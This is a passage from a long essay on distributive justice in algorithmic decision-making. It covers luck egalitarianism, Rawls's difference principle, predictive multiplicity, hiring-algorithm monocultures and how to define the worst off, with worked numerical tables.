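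In one of their examples, a fallible grader marks papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. In both groups, two-thirds of the A grades and two-thirds of the B grades are correct. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhists whose papers deserved an A got one, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims whose papers did. If a paper's quality justifies its grade, the grader is unfair to the Buddhists, even though an A is equally likely to be correct in either group.

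In the clustering example, the disabled applicant has a complaint under fair equality of chances if disabled applicants tend to do worse than others with equal claims. An applicant who lost five years to a rare illness that defines no social group has had equally bad luck, but under this principle that luck is not evidence of an unfair procedure. The principle therefore covers only part of what luck egalitarians care about, because a test for patterns across hundreds of decisions may miss the person with the largest burden.

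*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) calls the feature that justifies unequal outcomes a "claim differentiator". Designers choose it separately from the pattern of distribution, which could be equality, maximin, a guaranteed minimum or extra weight for the worst off, so they can combine luck egalitarianism with the difference principle. An employer could use the reason for a career break as the claim differentiator, then apply maximin among the applicants whose breaks were unchosen. Arneson has defended a more gradual combination, in which a benefit counts for more the worse off and the more deserving its recipient is.

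### Luck in the measure of similarity

Designers may also take a position on luck when they decide how to measure the difference between two people. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns gives the example of two candidates with the same exam mark, one of whom took the exam in a second language and may be the more qualified. If a college concludes that adversity lowers one group's scores on the SAT, an admissions test, by an average of 100 points, it can treat a score of 1500 from that group as similar to 1600 from another. If it concludes that the gap reflects personal choices, it makes no adjustment. The algorithm then applies the college's view.

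In the clustering example, an adjustment of this kind could bring the disabled applicant much closer to the k-means representative. If the employer disregards three of the applicant's five years away, the applicant moves from (5, 2) to (2, 2), the representative moves to (1.75, 2), and the distance between them falls from 2.50 to 0.25.

This is a real improvement if the three years have no bearing on the job. But suppose the applicant needs different working hours because of the disability, and the employer would have learned this from the applicant's own file. The adjustment then reduces the recorded burden without making the employer's decision fit the applicant any better.

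Group averages also fit individuals badly. A 100-point adjustment for a disadvantaged group helps a member who had expensive tutors but does nothing for a poor student outside the group. Luck egalitarians care about each person's luck, so for them the average is at best a substitute for better information.

### Whether effort can be told from luck

Effort depends partly on luck. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) describes a child from a circus family who has a gift for acrobatics. The child practises hard, the family responds with more training, and the child then practises harder. The child's skill is due to both luck and effort, and nobody can say how much is due to each.

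Rewarding effort is also difficult when talent affects how hard people try. The encyclopedia compares Adam, who has little talent and makes little effort, with Beatrice, who has a lot of talent and works hard. If their talents had been reversed, their efforts would have been too. Rewarding actual effort favours Beatrice, but Adam can object that he would have worked hard if he had her talent. A society could instead reward the average effort a person would make at different levels of talent. Two people who worked equally hard might then get different rewards because of how hard they would have worked with different talents.

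If a choice is a matter of luck whenever its causes are, then every choice is a matter of luck, because the causes of every choice go back to before the person's birth. Luck egalitarianism would then require strict equality. Many philosophers reject the premise and hold people responsible for actions that come from ordinary deliberation, as long as that deliberation responds to reasons, whatever its earlier causes. Roemer's method avoids the question by removing the influence of an agreed list of circumstances and treating what remains as effort.

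Arif Khan and colleagues think that the separation is often unnecessary. They see nothing wrong with acrobats raising children who become acrobats, but they think it is unfair when circumstances help or hinder people across a wide range of careers, as race often does. They also argue that employers need people who are qualified, not people who would have been qualified in a different life. A law firm might require all applicants to be certified paralegals and then draw lots for interviews, which gives more people a chance to gain experience. This seems a sensible way to hire, but luck egalitarians could still object on behalf of those whose bad luck kept them from getting certified.

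Even if the distinction between choice and luck is sound in theory, data rarely record choice. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) notes that a system applying luck egalitarianism would need people's levels of luck as an input, and that it is hard to isolate what is within someone's control. A credit file lists a missed payment but usually not whether the borrower had lost a job or taken a holiday. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) raises the same problem for rewards based on workers' contributions, which depend partly on natural talent.

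RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether people will reoffend, comes closer to distinguishing choice from luck. It uses 20 facts that a prisoner cannot change, such as age at the start of criminal activity, and 23 that can change, such as level of education. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built alternative models in which progress in rehabilitation always counts in a prisoner's favour. This gives prisoners some control over their scores. But an early first offence still counts against them, however unlucky their childhood was, because the models are meant to predict crime. Progress may also depend on luck, such as which courses a prison offers.

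### Chosen risks that seem to deserve no penalty

Deepak P gives the example of a job applicant who has a career break because their start-up failed. The applicant knowingly took the risk, so the failure is bad option luck. On a simple luck egalitarian view, any resulting disadvantage is just. Yet Deepak P thinks employers should not mark the applicant down heavily, and many people would agree.

Dworkin's idea of price is one way to explain this. The founder has already paid for the gamble in lost savings and salary. If the break does not make the founder worse at the job, a lower score is an extra penalty that does not correspond to anything other people gave up. This reply is weaker if founders lose relevant skills while away.

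Other luck egalitarians would revise the treatment of option luck. Peter Vallentyne thinks a state may tax the winners of gambles to compensate the losers, provided it announces the scheme in advance. He thinks justice requires such a scheme if it makes everyone's initial opportunities more valuable, as it might when people are very averse to risk. Defenders of "all-luck egalitarianism", a term from Shlomi Segall, go further, pointing out that people who choose to gamble still do not choose to lose. If two founders take the same risk and only one succeeds, the difference between them is due to luck.

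Some people bear costs because they chose to help others. Binns mentions critics who object to leaving people much worse off for giving up a lucrative career to do so. In the encyclopedia's starker case, someone enters a burning house to rescue another person and suffers burns that are expensive to treat. The burns are bad option luck by Dworkin's definition, but it is hard to believe that justice permits leaving the rescuer to pay for the treatment. An applicant who spent five years caring for a sick parent has a similar claim.

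The puppeteer, the founder and the carer could all have the same record as the disabled applicant. Adding one field marked "chosen" or "unchosen" would not be enough to sort them, because their choices differ in the burdens they place on other people and in whom they helped.

### Harshness and intrusive questions

Elizabeth Anderson influentially argued in 1999 that luck egalitarianism abandons people who choose badly and requires demeaning and intrusive judgements about how responsibly people have lived. Her own ideal is a society in which people relate to one another as equals.

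A common example of the first charge is a motorcyclist who knowingly rides without a helmet and is badly hurt. If option luck creates no claim to help, nobody owes the rider treatment as a matter of justice. An automated system that ranked emergency patients by responsibility could place the rider behind everyone whose injuries were unchosen, however urgently the rider needed care.

Some luck egalitarians reply that the rider has a claim to charity, which is different from justice. That may protect the rider less, since charity is easier to refuse. The economist Marc Fleurbaey instead adds a minimum below which nobody may fall, whatever they chose. Arneson points out that if the minimum is high and covers people who repeatedly act foolishly, others must keep paying for it. Fleurbaey's approach nonetheless looks the most plausible for automated decisions, because their stakes vary so much.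 Denying emergency care to a reckless rider is far worse than charging the rider more for insurance.

Jonathan Wolff developed the second charge. To be compensated for a lack of talent, people might have to prove to officials that they have none, and accept it themselves. Wolff calls such admissions "shameful revelations". In the clustering example, the disabled applicant would have to disclose a disability to have the distance adjusted. Luck egalitarians can answer that requiring these disclosures makes unlucky people even worse off, which is a reason within their own theory not to require them.

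That answer leaves the system with less information about luck. Designers can separate choice from luck more accurately by asking detailed personal questions, or they can rely on broad groups, as Roemer does, and misjudge individuals. The charge of intrusion and the complaint about missing data therefore conflict, and no algorithm can fully meet both.

### Whether a model's own error is bad luck

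A person may also suffer because of which model happens to process their record. Developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate overall but produce different results for some individuals. Singh and Castillo call this predictive multiplicity. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) compares the choice among such models to a coin toss by the developer.

For the person judged, the result of that choice looks like brute luck. Applicants usually do not know which models an employer considered, and cannot choose between them. Even the puppeteer, who chose that career, did not choose to be rejected by the model in use when an equally good one would have accepted the application.

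In many cases the bad luck will be partly the result of choice and partly brute. The encyclopedia describes a farmer who must choose between a 75 percent risk of losing a crop to cold and a 70 percent risk of losing it to flooding. If the farmer takes the first risk and loses the crop, most of the bad luck is brute, because the choice made only a small difference. Suppose 6 of 10 equally accurate models would reject the puppeteer, and 4 of the 10 would have rejected the same person after an ordinary career. The choice of career raised the risk of rejection from 40 to 60 percent, so by the same reasoning most of that risk did not come from the puppeteer's choice.

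This disagreement also weakens one of the assumptions that Heidari and colleagues identified. Predictive value parity fits Roemer's approach only if a prediction measures what a person is accountable for. If equally accurate models give the same person different predictions, at least some of the difference between people's predictions does not come from their conduct.

A bank may tell a rejected borrower what to change to qualify for a loan. *Systemizing Multiplicity* points out that this advice can become invalid when the bank updates its model. A borrower who spent a year following it has made the responsible choice and may still be refused.

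Some equally accurate models disagree more often than others. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2021–2022 admissions cycle. They built two models using the same features and method but slightly different past data. The models were similarly accurate overall, but more than 70 percent of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking under one model than under the other.

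Singh and Castillo found less disagreement in Catalonia, using records of about 17,500 releases from prison. They measured agreement as the chance that two models drawn at random give a person the same answer. If 7 of 10 models rate someone low risk and 3 rate them high risk, that chance is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent, and it cannot fall below 50 percent for any yes/no prediction. Their models agreed substantially more often than the theoretical worst case for the whole dataset, even though they weighted the same facts differently. The two studies are hard to compare directly because moving from one tenth of a ranking to the next is a much smaller change than moving from low to high risk.

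A disagreement between models becomes a burden only if it affects a decision. Lee and colleagues tested this by randomly choosing which model's score admissions officers saw with each application. Seeing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the two scores were far apart. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. By contrast, Lee and colleagues cite research on felony sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores led to longer sentences. If software makes the final decision, the choice of model affects the person directly, without any human judgement in between.

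One response is to choose the model at random, so that the luck is at least impartial. Vallentyne might accept this, because his version of luck egalitarianism requires equal initial prospects but not compensation for all later bad luck. A standard objection to his view is that a caste society could satisfy it by assigning babies to castes in a fair lottery. Choosing the model at random also fails to equalise prospects if some people's records lead more of the models to misjudge them.

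Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the similarly accurate models assigns. Nobody then gets a higher score merely because the developer picked one of those models over another. They found the policy effective against arbitrary predictions. But because it can only lower scores, it may rate more future reoffenders as low risk than any one of the models would. This could harm victims of crime, who did not choose it either. The policy is also hard to apply when people compete for a fixed number of places. If every job applicant got their most favourable score, more people might qualify than the employer could hire, and the employer would still need a way to choose among them.

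## The case for judging institutions instead of single algorithms

The methods described so far judge one system at a time. But the same person may apply for a loan, a job and a flat within a few months, and all three decisions affect that person's life. Some philosophers therefore argue that theories of distributive justice apply to a society's institutions, such as its taxes, schools and employment law, and not to single algorithms.

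Computer scientists recognised the problem early. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), in which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined individual fairness, calls its approach "local". It quotes the economist H. Peyton Young, who wrote that nothing like the market's invisible hand turns small fair decisions into a just society.

### Why Rawls limited his principles to the basic structure

An essay from the Prindle Institute for Ethics (2026) lists what Rawls included in the basic structure: the political constitution, an independent judiciary, legally recognised forms of property, the economic structure and the family. The list does not include firms or their hiring programs.

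In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls limits his principles to the basic structure partly because it affects people deeply and from birth. A person can turn down a job or leave a club, but nobody chooses the property laws and schools they grow up with.

In a later essay, "The Basic Structure as Subject", Rawls adds that fair deals can have unfair results when enough of them accumulate. Parents who leave a house to their children cheat nobody, and neither does a firm that buys a rival at a fair price. After several decades of such deals, a few families and firms may own so much that other people can no longer bargain with them as equals. The people making each deal cannot foresee or prevent this. He therefore makes institutions responsible for correcting it, for example through inheritance taxes. Individuals and firms can then follow simpler rules, such as keeping contracts and not committing fraud.

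Rawls also rejects the idea that justice consists of dividing a stock of goods among known people. What people are owed depends partly on what they have done and agreed to. If an employer promises a bonus to whoever sells the most, the best seller has a claim to it even if a colleague is poorer. Rawls thinks that when the rules of the basic structure are just and people follow them, the resulting shares are just too, whatever they are. He calls this pure procedural justice. It has a practical advantage, since nobody has to track everyone's changing position.

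In a 1974 article on maximin, Rawls wrote that the rule was not meant for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor treats patients or a university treats students. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) similarly separates maximin from the difference principle, which it describes as maximin applied in a particular context and under specific conditions. It gives an example of a single allocation in which ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, but only forty units are available. Equal division gives everyone four units, so everyone dies, although forty units could have saved eight people. Maximin recommends equal division when applied to units, but ranks all the options equally when applied to survival, because somebody dies under every option.

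In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls says that the principles for the basic structure limit the rules of firms, universities and other associations without fully determining them. An employer may not break laws that protect fair equality of opportunity, but it can choose among many hiring policies within those laws. It could adopt a maximin policy, but Rawls's theory would not require it to.

### Fair decisions that add up badly

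Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that many Rawlsian proposals for algorithms tacitly assume that if every separate decision satisfies the difference principle, society as a whole will too. Strict equality does add up in this way, since people who get equal shares in every decision also have equal totals, but the difference principle does not.

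Suppose two decisions affect Nora and Sam. In the first, the options are a benefit of 1 for Nora and 9 for Sam, or 2 for each. In the second, the options are 9 for Nora and 1 for Sam, or 2 for each. Maximin selects the equal option both times, because the lowest benefit is 2 under that option and 1 under the other.

| Choices | First decision (Nora, Sam) | Second decision (Nora, Sam) | Nora's total | Sam's total |
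|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin both times | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unequal options, different losers | 1, 9 | 9, 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Unequal options, same loser | 1, 9 | 1, 9 | 2 | 18 |

Nora and Sam each end up with 4, although the two rejected options together would have given each of them 10. Someone who applied maximin to the totals would have chosen the unequal option both times.

Leximin gives the same wrong result here, because it also compares the lowest benefits first. Some versions of the argument are weaker because they use options with the same lowest benefit. If the first decision were between (2, 5) and (2, 2), and the second between (6, 2) and (2, 2), maximin would rank the two options equally each time. Leximin would select the unequal option each time, for totals of 8 and 7, which is also what it would select if the two decisions were judged together.

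*Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) notes that philosophers usually interpret the difference principle as leximin, although Rawls meant it to give priority to the total or average benefits of a whole group. The example with benefits of 1 and 9 also works on Rawls's reading if Nora and Sam stand for two social groups and the numbers are their average benefits.

A reply in the same journal, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), agrees that applying the principle locally is not enough to make society fair, and supports this with examples and simulations. It suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, may do more to reduce inequality. It also criticises the limits of Rawls's political philosophy.

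The argument shows only that local maximin can fail. If Nora loses both times, as in the last row of the table, she ends up with 2, half of what local maximin would have given her. In that case, local maximin protects the person who is worst off overall.

The difference grows with the number of decisions. Suppose there are ten, each with a choice between 2 for both people and a split of 1 and 9. Local maximin chooses the equal option every time, which gives each person 20. If a coin toss decides who gets the 9 each time, each person can expect 50 from the unequal options, and the chance that either ends up with less than 20 is about 2 percent. But if Nora has a 10 percent chance of getting the 9 each time, she can expect 18 and has a 74 percent chance of ending up with less than 20. With these payoffs, local maximin gives Nora a higher expected total whenever her chance of getting the 9 is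 below one in eight.

Adding up benefits also assumes that a gain in one decision can make up for a loss in another. That is reasonable for two scholarships, but not if the first decision denies someone emergency treatment, since the patient may not live to benefit from the second.

### Whether the same people lose each time

The case against local maximin therefore depends on whether bad decisions fall on different people or keep falling on the same ones. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) describes three companies that each wrongly reject two of the same ten excellent candidates. If they all reject the same two, those two get no offers. If each company rejects a different pair, six candidates lose one opportunity each, but everyone still gets an offer. Each company's error rate is 20 percent either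 way, so looking at the companies separately would not reveal the difference.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this:

(share of people whom every system fails) / (share expected if the systems failed people independently)

If two systems each fail 10 percent of people and their failures are independent, 1 percent of people will be failed by both. If the actual share is 4 percent, the measure is 4, because that is four times the share expected under independence.

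The researchers tested whether models fail the same people more often when developers train them on the same data. One dataset covered 1,000 German credit contracts, and another came from US census surveys of 3.6 million people. For each person in the census data, three models predicted employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance. The researchers compared models trained on the same people's records with models that were each trained on different people's records from the same source. They ran 25 trials for each setting.

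Models with shared training data generally failed the same individuals more often, although there were exceptions. Error rates were almost the same whether or not the models shared data, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the effect. Checking by race would also have missed most of it, because the measure of shared failures stayed near 1 for racial groups even when it was higher for individuals.

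Sharing a model had less consistent effects. Developers often adapt one large general model to many tasks, and Bommasani, Creel and colleagues expected the resulting systems to fail the same people more often. In tests on photographs, separate models trained from scratch did this more than models adapted from a shared one. Tests on text mostly matched the prediction. All these experiments measured errors on research datasets, not real rejections.

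Toups and colleagues studied three commercial systems for each task, using eleven datasets. On one set of 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 percent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 percent of the recordings, but all three failed on 12.9 percent. Joint failures were more common than expected by chance in all eleven datasets. Some recordings may be harder to understand, and this comparison does not adjust for that.

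Updates to these systems did little for the people whom every system failed. When a company improved its system, on average only 10 percent of the newly correct answers were for cases that both rival systems got wrong, although such cases made up 27 percent of the errors it could have fixed. In one year, Amazon's system for judging the tone of text improved on 303 items in one dataset, but each of those items had already been judged correctly by at least one rival. Making a single system more accurate may therefore do very little for the people who are worst off across all of them.

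The best evidence about real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It uses records of about 4.2 million applications made by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used models from one vendor, pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. Employers probably rejected most applicants the models did not recommend, though the data do not include final hiring decisions.

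The models recommended rejection every time for 10 percent of people who applied for four positions and 4 percent of those who applied for ten. If each decision were an independent coin toss, about 6 percent would fail all four and 0.1 percent would fail all ten. The models passed slightly more than half of applicants, so independent decisions at that rate would have produced even fewer repeated failures.

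One reason to judge institutions instead of single algorithms is that pymetrics stored an applicant's results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days, so a poor performance on its games could count against someone for most of a year. Different companies also shared 42 of the models, so someone who applied to two companies with the same model could get the same score from both.

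The researchers also tested 939 applicants on 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But when the researchers simulated applicants applying more widely to the kinds of jobs that similar people sought, it took 25 applications to bring the share who failed every time below 0.1 percent, compared with the ten it would have taken if the decisions were independent.

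These findings do not establish that the models caused all the repeated rejections. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues had no separate measure of how suitable the applicants were, and an unsuitable applicant might be rejected everywhere even if people made the decisions. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, in which repeated rejections matched what chance would predict. That contrast is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, which removed an important reason for employers to agree on whom to reject.

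Even so, hiring through one vendor looks more like the last row of the table than the middle one, which favours protecting the worst off within each system. It is unclear how far this extends beyond hiring. Someone who keeps failing the games may have no trouble getting a mortgage, and none of these studies follows real decisions about the same people from hiring into lending or housing.

### When the number of places is fixed

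If several employers reject the same person, they must be accepting someone else. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that when the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up jobless whether or not firms share an algorithm. A firm whose first choice has already taken another job hires the next person on the list. So a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another, even if all the firms use the same ranking.

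In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3 percent that independent random choices would produce. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, so better models may not solve the problem.

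They then simulated a market in which each of 30 firms hired one person and each applicant could accept only one job. When all the firms used the same model, the people who got jobs ended up at firms they liked better, because the top-ranked applicants received many offers and could choose among them. Applying widely also mattered less. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one. When all the firms used the same model, they were only about twice as likely, which helps people who have little time to apply.

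These results don't mean that a shared model is better for the worst off. The average match improved only among people who were hired, and the difference principle is concerned with those who were not. For them, it matters most whether they are still jobless the following year.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm need not leave out the same people every year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, leaving B without a job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B still has no job. With one shared ranking, the person left out changes whenever the person in last place changes. A good algorithm would also account for new qualifications and recent work, so people could move up.

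This reply depends on how quickly rankings respond to changes in people's lives, and a vendor that reuses game results for 330 days is slow to update them. It also depends on places being scarce, which is true of jobs but not of medical diagnoses, since a correct diagnosis for one patient does not use up anyone else's. Toups and colleagues found that models for diagnosing skin conditions were more likely to all be right or all be wrong on images of darker skin. Dermatologists agreed with one another more than the models did overall, but the dermatologists' agreement did not vary with skin tone.

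### Predictions and the policies that use them

Another reason to look beyond the algorithm is that a prediction does not determine how it should be used. Kuppler and colleagues distinguish the fairness of a prediction from the justice of the rule that uses it to allocate benefits. Suppose an employment agency correctly predicts that one jobseeker has a 70 percent chance of still being out of work in a year and another has a 40 percent chance. The agency could offer its only training place to the first jobseeker, who is at greater risk, or to the second, if training would help that person more. Both policies use the same accurate predictions, but each leaves a different jobseeker without training.

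On this view, measures such as error rates apply to the prediction, and the difference principle applies to the policy. A legislature can debate and change the policy without understanding or retraining the model. But this division does not settle who should bear the remaining errors. If the prediction is wrong more often for some jobseekers, they may miss out under any policy that relies on it.

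Other critics compare research on fair algorithms to what Rawls called ideal theory, which describes a just society whose members generally follow its rules. Researchers often choose one feature of that society, such as equal loan approval rates for two groups, and treat any reduction in the gap between them as progress. But the same gap can have different causes. A bank may approve one group less often because it has poor data about them, or because their wages are too low to cover the repayments. Approving more loans could help in the first case, but in the second it could leave people with debts they cannot pay. Focusing on the gap also makes the bank's developers responsible for fixing it, even if employers or governments are better able to remove the cause.

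Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point more simply. A perfectly just society might have no soup kitchens, but closing soup kitchens would not make an unjust society better.

*What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) argues, more hopefully, that fairness can become possible over time if people work together to remove the inequalities that feed into local decisions. In the COMPAS dispute, for example, a single predictor could meet both standards of fairness if social policy equalized the recorded reoffending rates of black and white defendants.

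Such changes may take decades, and a bank that has to decide on loans tomorrow cannot introduce a basic income. Buijsman (2023) takes a middle position. The difference principle concerns the long-term welfare of society's worst off, so it does not require designers to minimise the largest error in every system. But designers can still use it to choose between fairness measures, by picking the one that would do most for those people over time. The information needed to make that choice is often missing, which makes this advice hard to follow.

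### Domination, exclusion and disrespect

The positions so far disagree about which shares to compare. Elizabeth Anderson's ideal, relational equality, is more about whether people relate to one another as equals than about their shares. Two people might have the same income while one has to obey the other's every whim. Anderson would object to this relationship, even though comparing their incomes would reveal nothing wrong.

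Bommasani and colleagues (2022) use her view to explain why repeated rejection is worse than the sum of the individual rejections. Employers in one sector will often agree about who the best candidates are, and losing one job to a better candidate is not an injustice. But someone whom every employer rejects loses the freedom to choose an occupation and the recognition that comes from contributing to shared work, and may also find it harder to take part in society as an equal. The harm therefore rises sharply when a person loses their last opportunity.

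It is hard to list the burdens a single system imposes without knowing what other options people have. A rejection may count as a burden of 1 if the applicant has five other offers and 10 if there are none. The employer cannot tell from its own data which number is right, so even a designer who accepts maximin needs to know about other systems to apply it properly.

But combined results can look fair when the results for some positions are not. Across all the positions in the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants who reported their race and 58.3 percent of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a warning line. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, 10.6 percent of the positions they could test fell below that line for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received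 about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The researchers give the example of a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. The totals for men and women might be equal, but each set of recommendations would still deserve scrutiny.

Binns distinguishes harms of distribution from harms of representation, which concern how a system portrays people rather than what share of something they receive. A search engine that shows almost only men in image results for "chief executive" has not refused anyone a job, but it may reinforce the idea that women do not belong in such roles. Neither a better tax system nor maximin would correct this, so someone has to examine the search engine itself.

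### When an algorithm is part of the basic structure

Defenders of Rawlsian algorithms can reply that some systems are large enough to count as institutions. A program that calculates taxes or benefits for a whole country affects people from birth, and they cannot switch to another one. If its designers ask which formula would most improve the prospects of the poorest group, they are applying the difference principle to the kind of institution Rawls had in mind. Gabriel's argument about AI and the basic structure supports this reply.

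Powerful private systems are a less clear case. Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023, more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from a single hiring vendor, HireVue. In *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, Westerstrand (2025) uses the idea of the basic structure to analyse systems that reach into much of social life, and argues that regulation alone cannot deal with the power of the companies that provide them.

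Philosophers also disagree about where the basic structure ends. Samuel Freeman discusses David Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kevin Kordana's view that Rawls's principles, including the difference principle, should shape private law, such as the law of property, contracts and compensation for injuries. Freeman and Samuel Scheffler have defended modified versions of this view. If they are right, the difference principle bears on the laws governing how lenders and employers may use algorithms, but it would not follow that each lender must use maximin in its own model.

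Even a national benefits system is only one part of the basic structure, and Rawls's principles apply to all the parts together. Suppose designers can raise the poorest household's benefit by $20 a week, but the increase would put the household over the income limit for housing aid worth $30 a week. Maximin applied only to the benefits system favours the increase, even though it would leave the household $10 a week worse off. The aggregation problem therefore also arises between large institutions.

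Another reply, which does not depend on size, draws on Otsuka's defence of the difference principle. That defence rests on what others can justify to the person who does worst, and a rejected applicant can reasonably ask an employer for a justification. If there is no generous welfare state, the employer cannot point to one in reply. But the strength of the applicant's complaint still depends on what happens elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan describe a related argument by the philosopher Kathleen Creel about people whom every firm's software screens out. Creel thinks they could reasonably reject the whole arrangement if a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion instead of moving it to other people. Her argument applies the test of justifiability to the combined effect of many firms' decisions.

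Designers could try to account for other systems by recording each person's overall position instead of the burden from one decision. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that regulators obtain data from hiring vendors, which often hold the results of one person's applications to many employers. Privacy rules may limit this, and a vendor's records would not cover loans, housing or benefits. A single employer has much less information, and usually cannot tell whether the applicant with the largest burden on its list has ten other offers or none.

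## Who counts as worst off, and how their burden is measured

The applicant who bears the largest burden on an employer's list may not be someone Rawls would have counted among the least advantaged. Anyone who wants to put the worst off first has to decide who they are and what makes them worse off. Supporters of maximin disagree on both questions, and their answers can change which design maximin selects.

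### A social group or a single person

The worst off in Rawls's theory are a group, not "literally the worst off individual". *Who are the least advantaged?* reports that he suggested defining this group as either everyone with less than half the median income and wealth or everyone with less income and wealth than the average unskilled worker. He admitted that any such cutoff is partly arbitrary.

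According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls later narrowed the definition of the least advantaged to people who take a full part in society and the economy, and whose physical needs and mental capacities are within the "normal range". He worried that extreme cases would arouse pity and anxiety, and distract from how people who cooperate should share what they produce. People with serious disabilities have claims under other principles, including fair equality of opportunity. Those who could work but refuse to must support themselves, so even Rawls makes some allowance for choice.

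Algorithms use other units, such as the record farthest from its representative, the demographic group with the highest error rate or the worst-served share of users. None of these depends on income or social class.

Suppose a system affects two people in group A and two in group B, and its designers have two options. The numbers are benefits, so higher is better.

| | Group A | Group B | Lowest group average | Lowest individual benefit | Average of the worst-off half |
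|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1, 9 | 5, 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Option 2 | 3, 9 | 3, 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Maximin over groups selects option 1, because both groups average 5 under it, while group B averages 4 under option 2. Maximin over individuals selects option 2, because nobody has less than 3 under it. A rule that protects the worst-off half ranks the two options equally.

The total benefit is 20 under both options. Option 2 raises one member of A from 1 to 3 and lowers one member of B from 5 to 3. Otsuka's comparison of complaints favours option 2, since the person in A gains as much as the person in B loses and would otherwise be much worse off. The group average doesn't show that complaint because the other member of A has 9. Option 1 would be easier to defend if the members of A shared their benefits, as a family might, or if B were already disadvantaged in ways the numbers don't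 include.

Measuring burden by group has practical advantages. A single extreme record may contain a mistake, and one decision is weak evidence of a person's risk of error. A group's error rate based on hundreds of decisions is much more reliable.

### Where to draw the line

One compromise is to give priority to a group, as Rawls did, but to define it by how little its members have. Small losses to some members could then be acceptable if others in the group gained more. *Who are the least advantaged?* proves that this compromise is harder to achieve than it seems.

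To see the problem, suppose that the least advantaged are all those with less than the average benefit, and compare four designs.

| Design | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average | Below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 9 | 20 | 10 | Persons 1 and 2 |
| X | 2 | 10 | 10 | 7.3 | Person 1 |
| Y | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.7 | Person 1 |
| Z | 4 | 5 | 20 | 9.7 | Persons 1 and 2 |

Each design is better than the one above it for everyone who is below average in either of the two. Persons 1 and 2 both gain from W to X, and again from Y to Z. From X to Y, person 1 gains and person 2 loses 6, but person 2 is not below average in either design. If the least advantaged have priority, then X is better than W, Y is better than X, and Z is better than Y, so Z should be better than W. But the ranking is circular, because comparing W and Z directly favours W, where persons 1 and 2 average 5, compared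 with 4.5 in Z.

The same thing can happen with any line set at up to 100 percent of the average or the median, if the worst-off person is below it. The only way to avoid circular rankings is never to rank one design above another whose worst-off person has more, which is close to leximin. One of Rawls's own definitions uses such a line, half the median, so avoiding circular rankings under it means putting the worst-off individual first, whom he said he did not mean.

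A line set at a fixed distance above the worst-off person's benefit avoids circular rankings. If the line is 5 units above that benefit, and benefits count only up to the line, then benefits of 1, 5 and 10 count as 1, 5 and 6, a total of 12, while benefits of 2, 2 and 10 count as 2, 2 and 7, a total of 11. The first design ranks higher although its worst-off person has less. But the line is at 6 for one design and 7 for the other, which seems an odd way to compare them. Using the same line for both can make the rankings circular again, and it is an open question whether any version avoids this without becoming close to leximin.

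Designers could instead protect a fixed share of people. In the table, the two worst-off people average 5 in W, 6 in X, 3.5 in Y and 4.5 in Z, which gives a consistent ranking. But the protected share can include people who are not badly off compared with others. In X, it includes someone with a benefit of 10, as much as anyone has.

### Individuals and groups as separate questions

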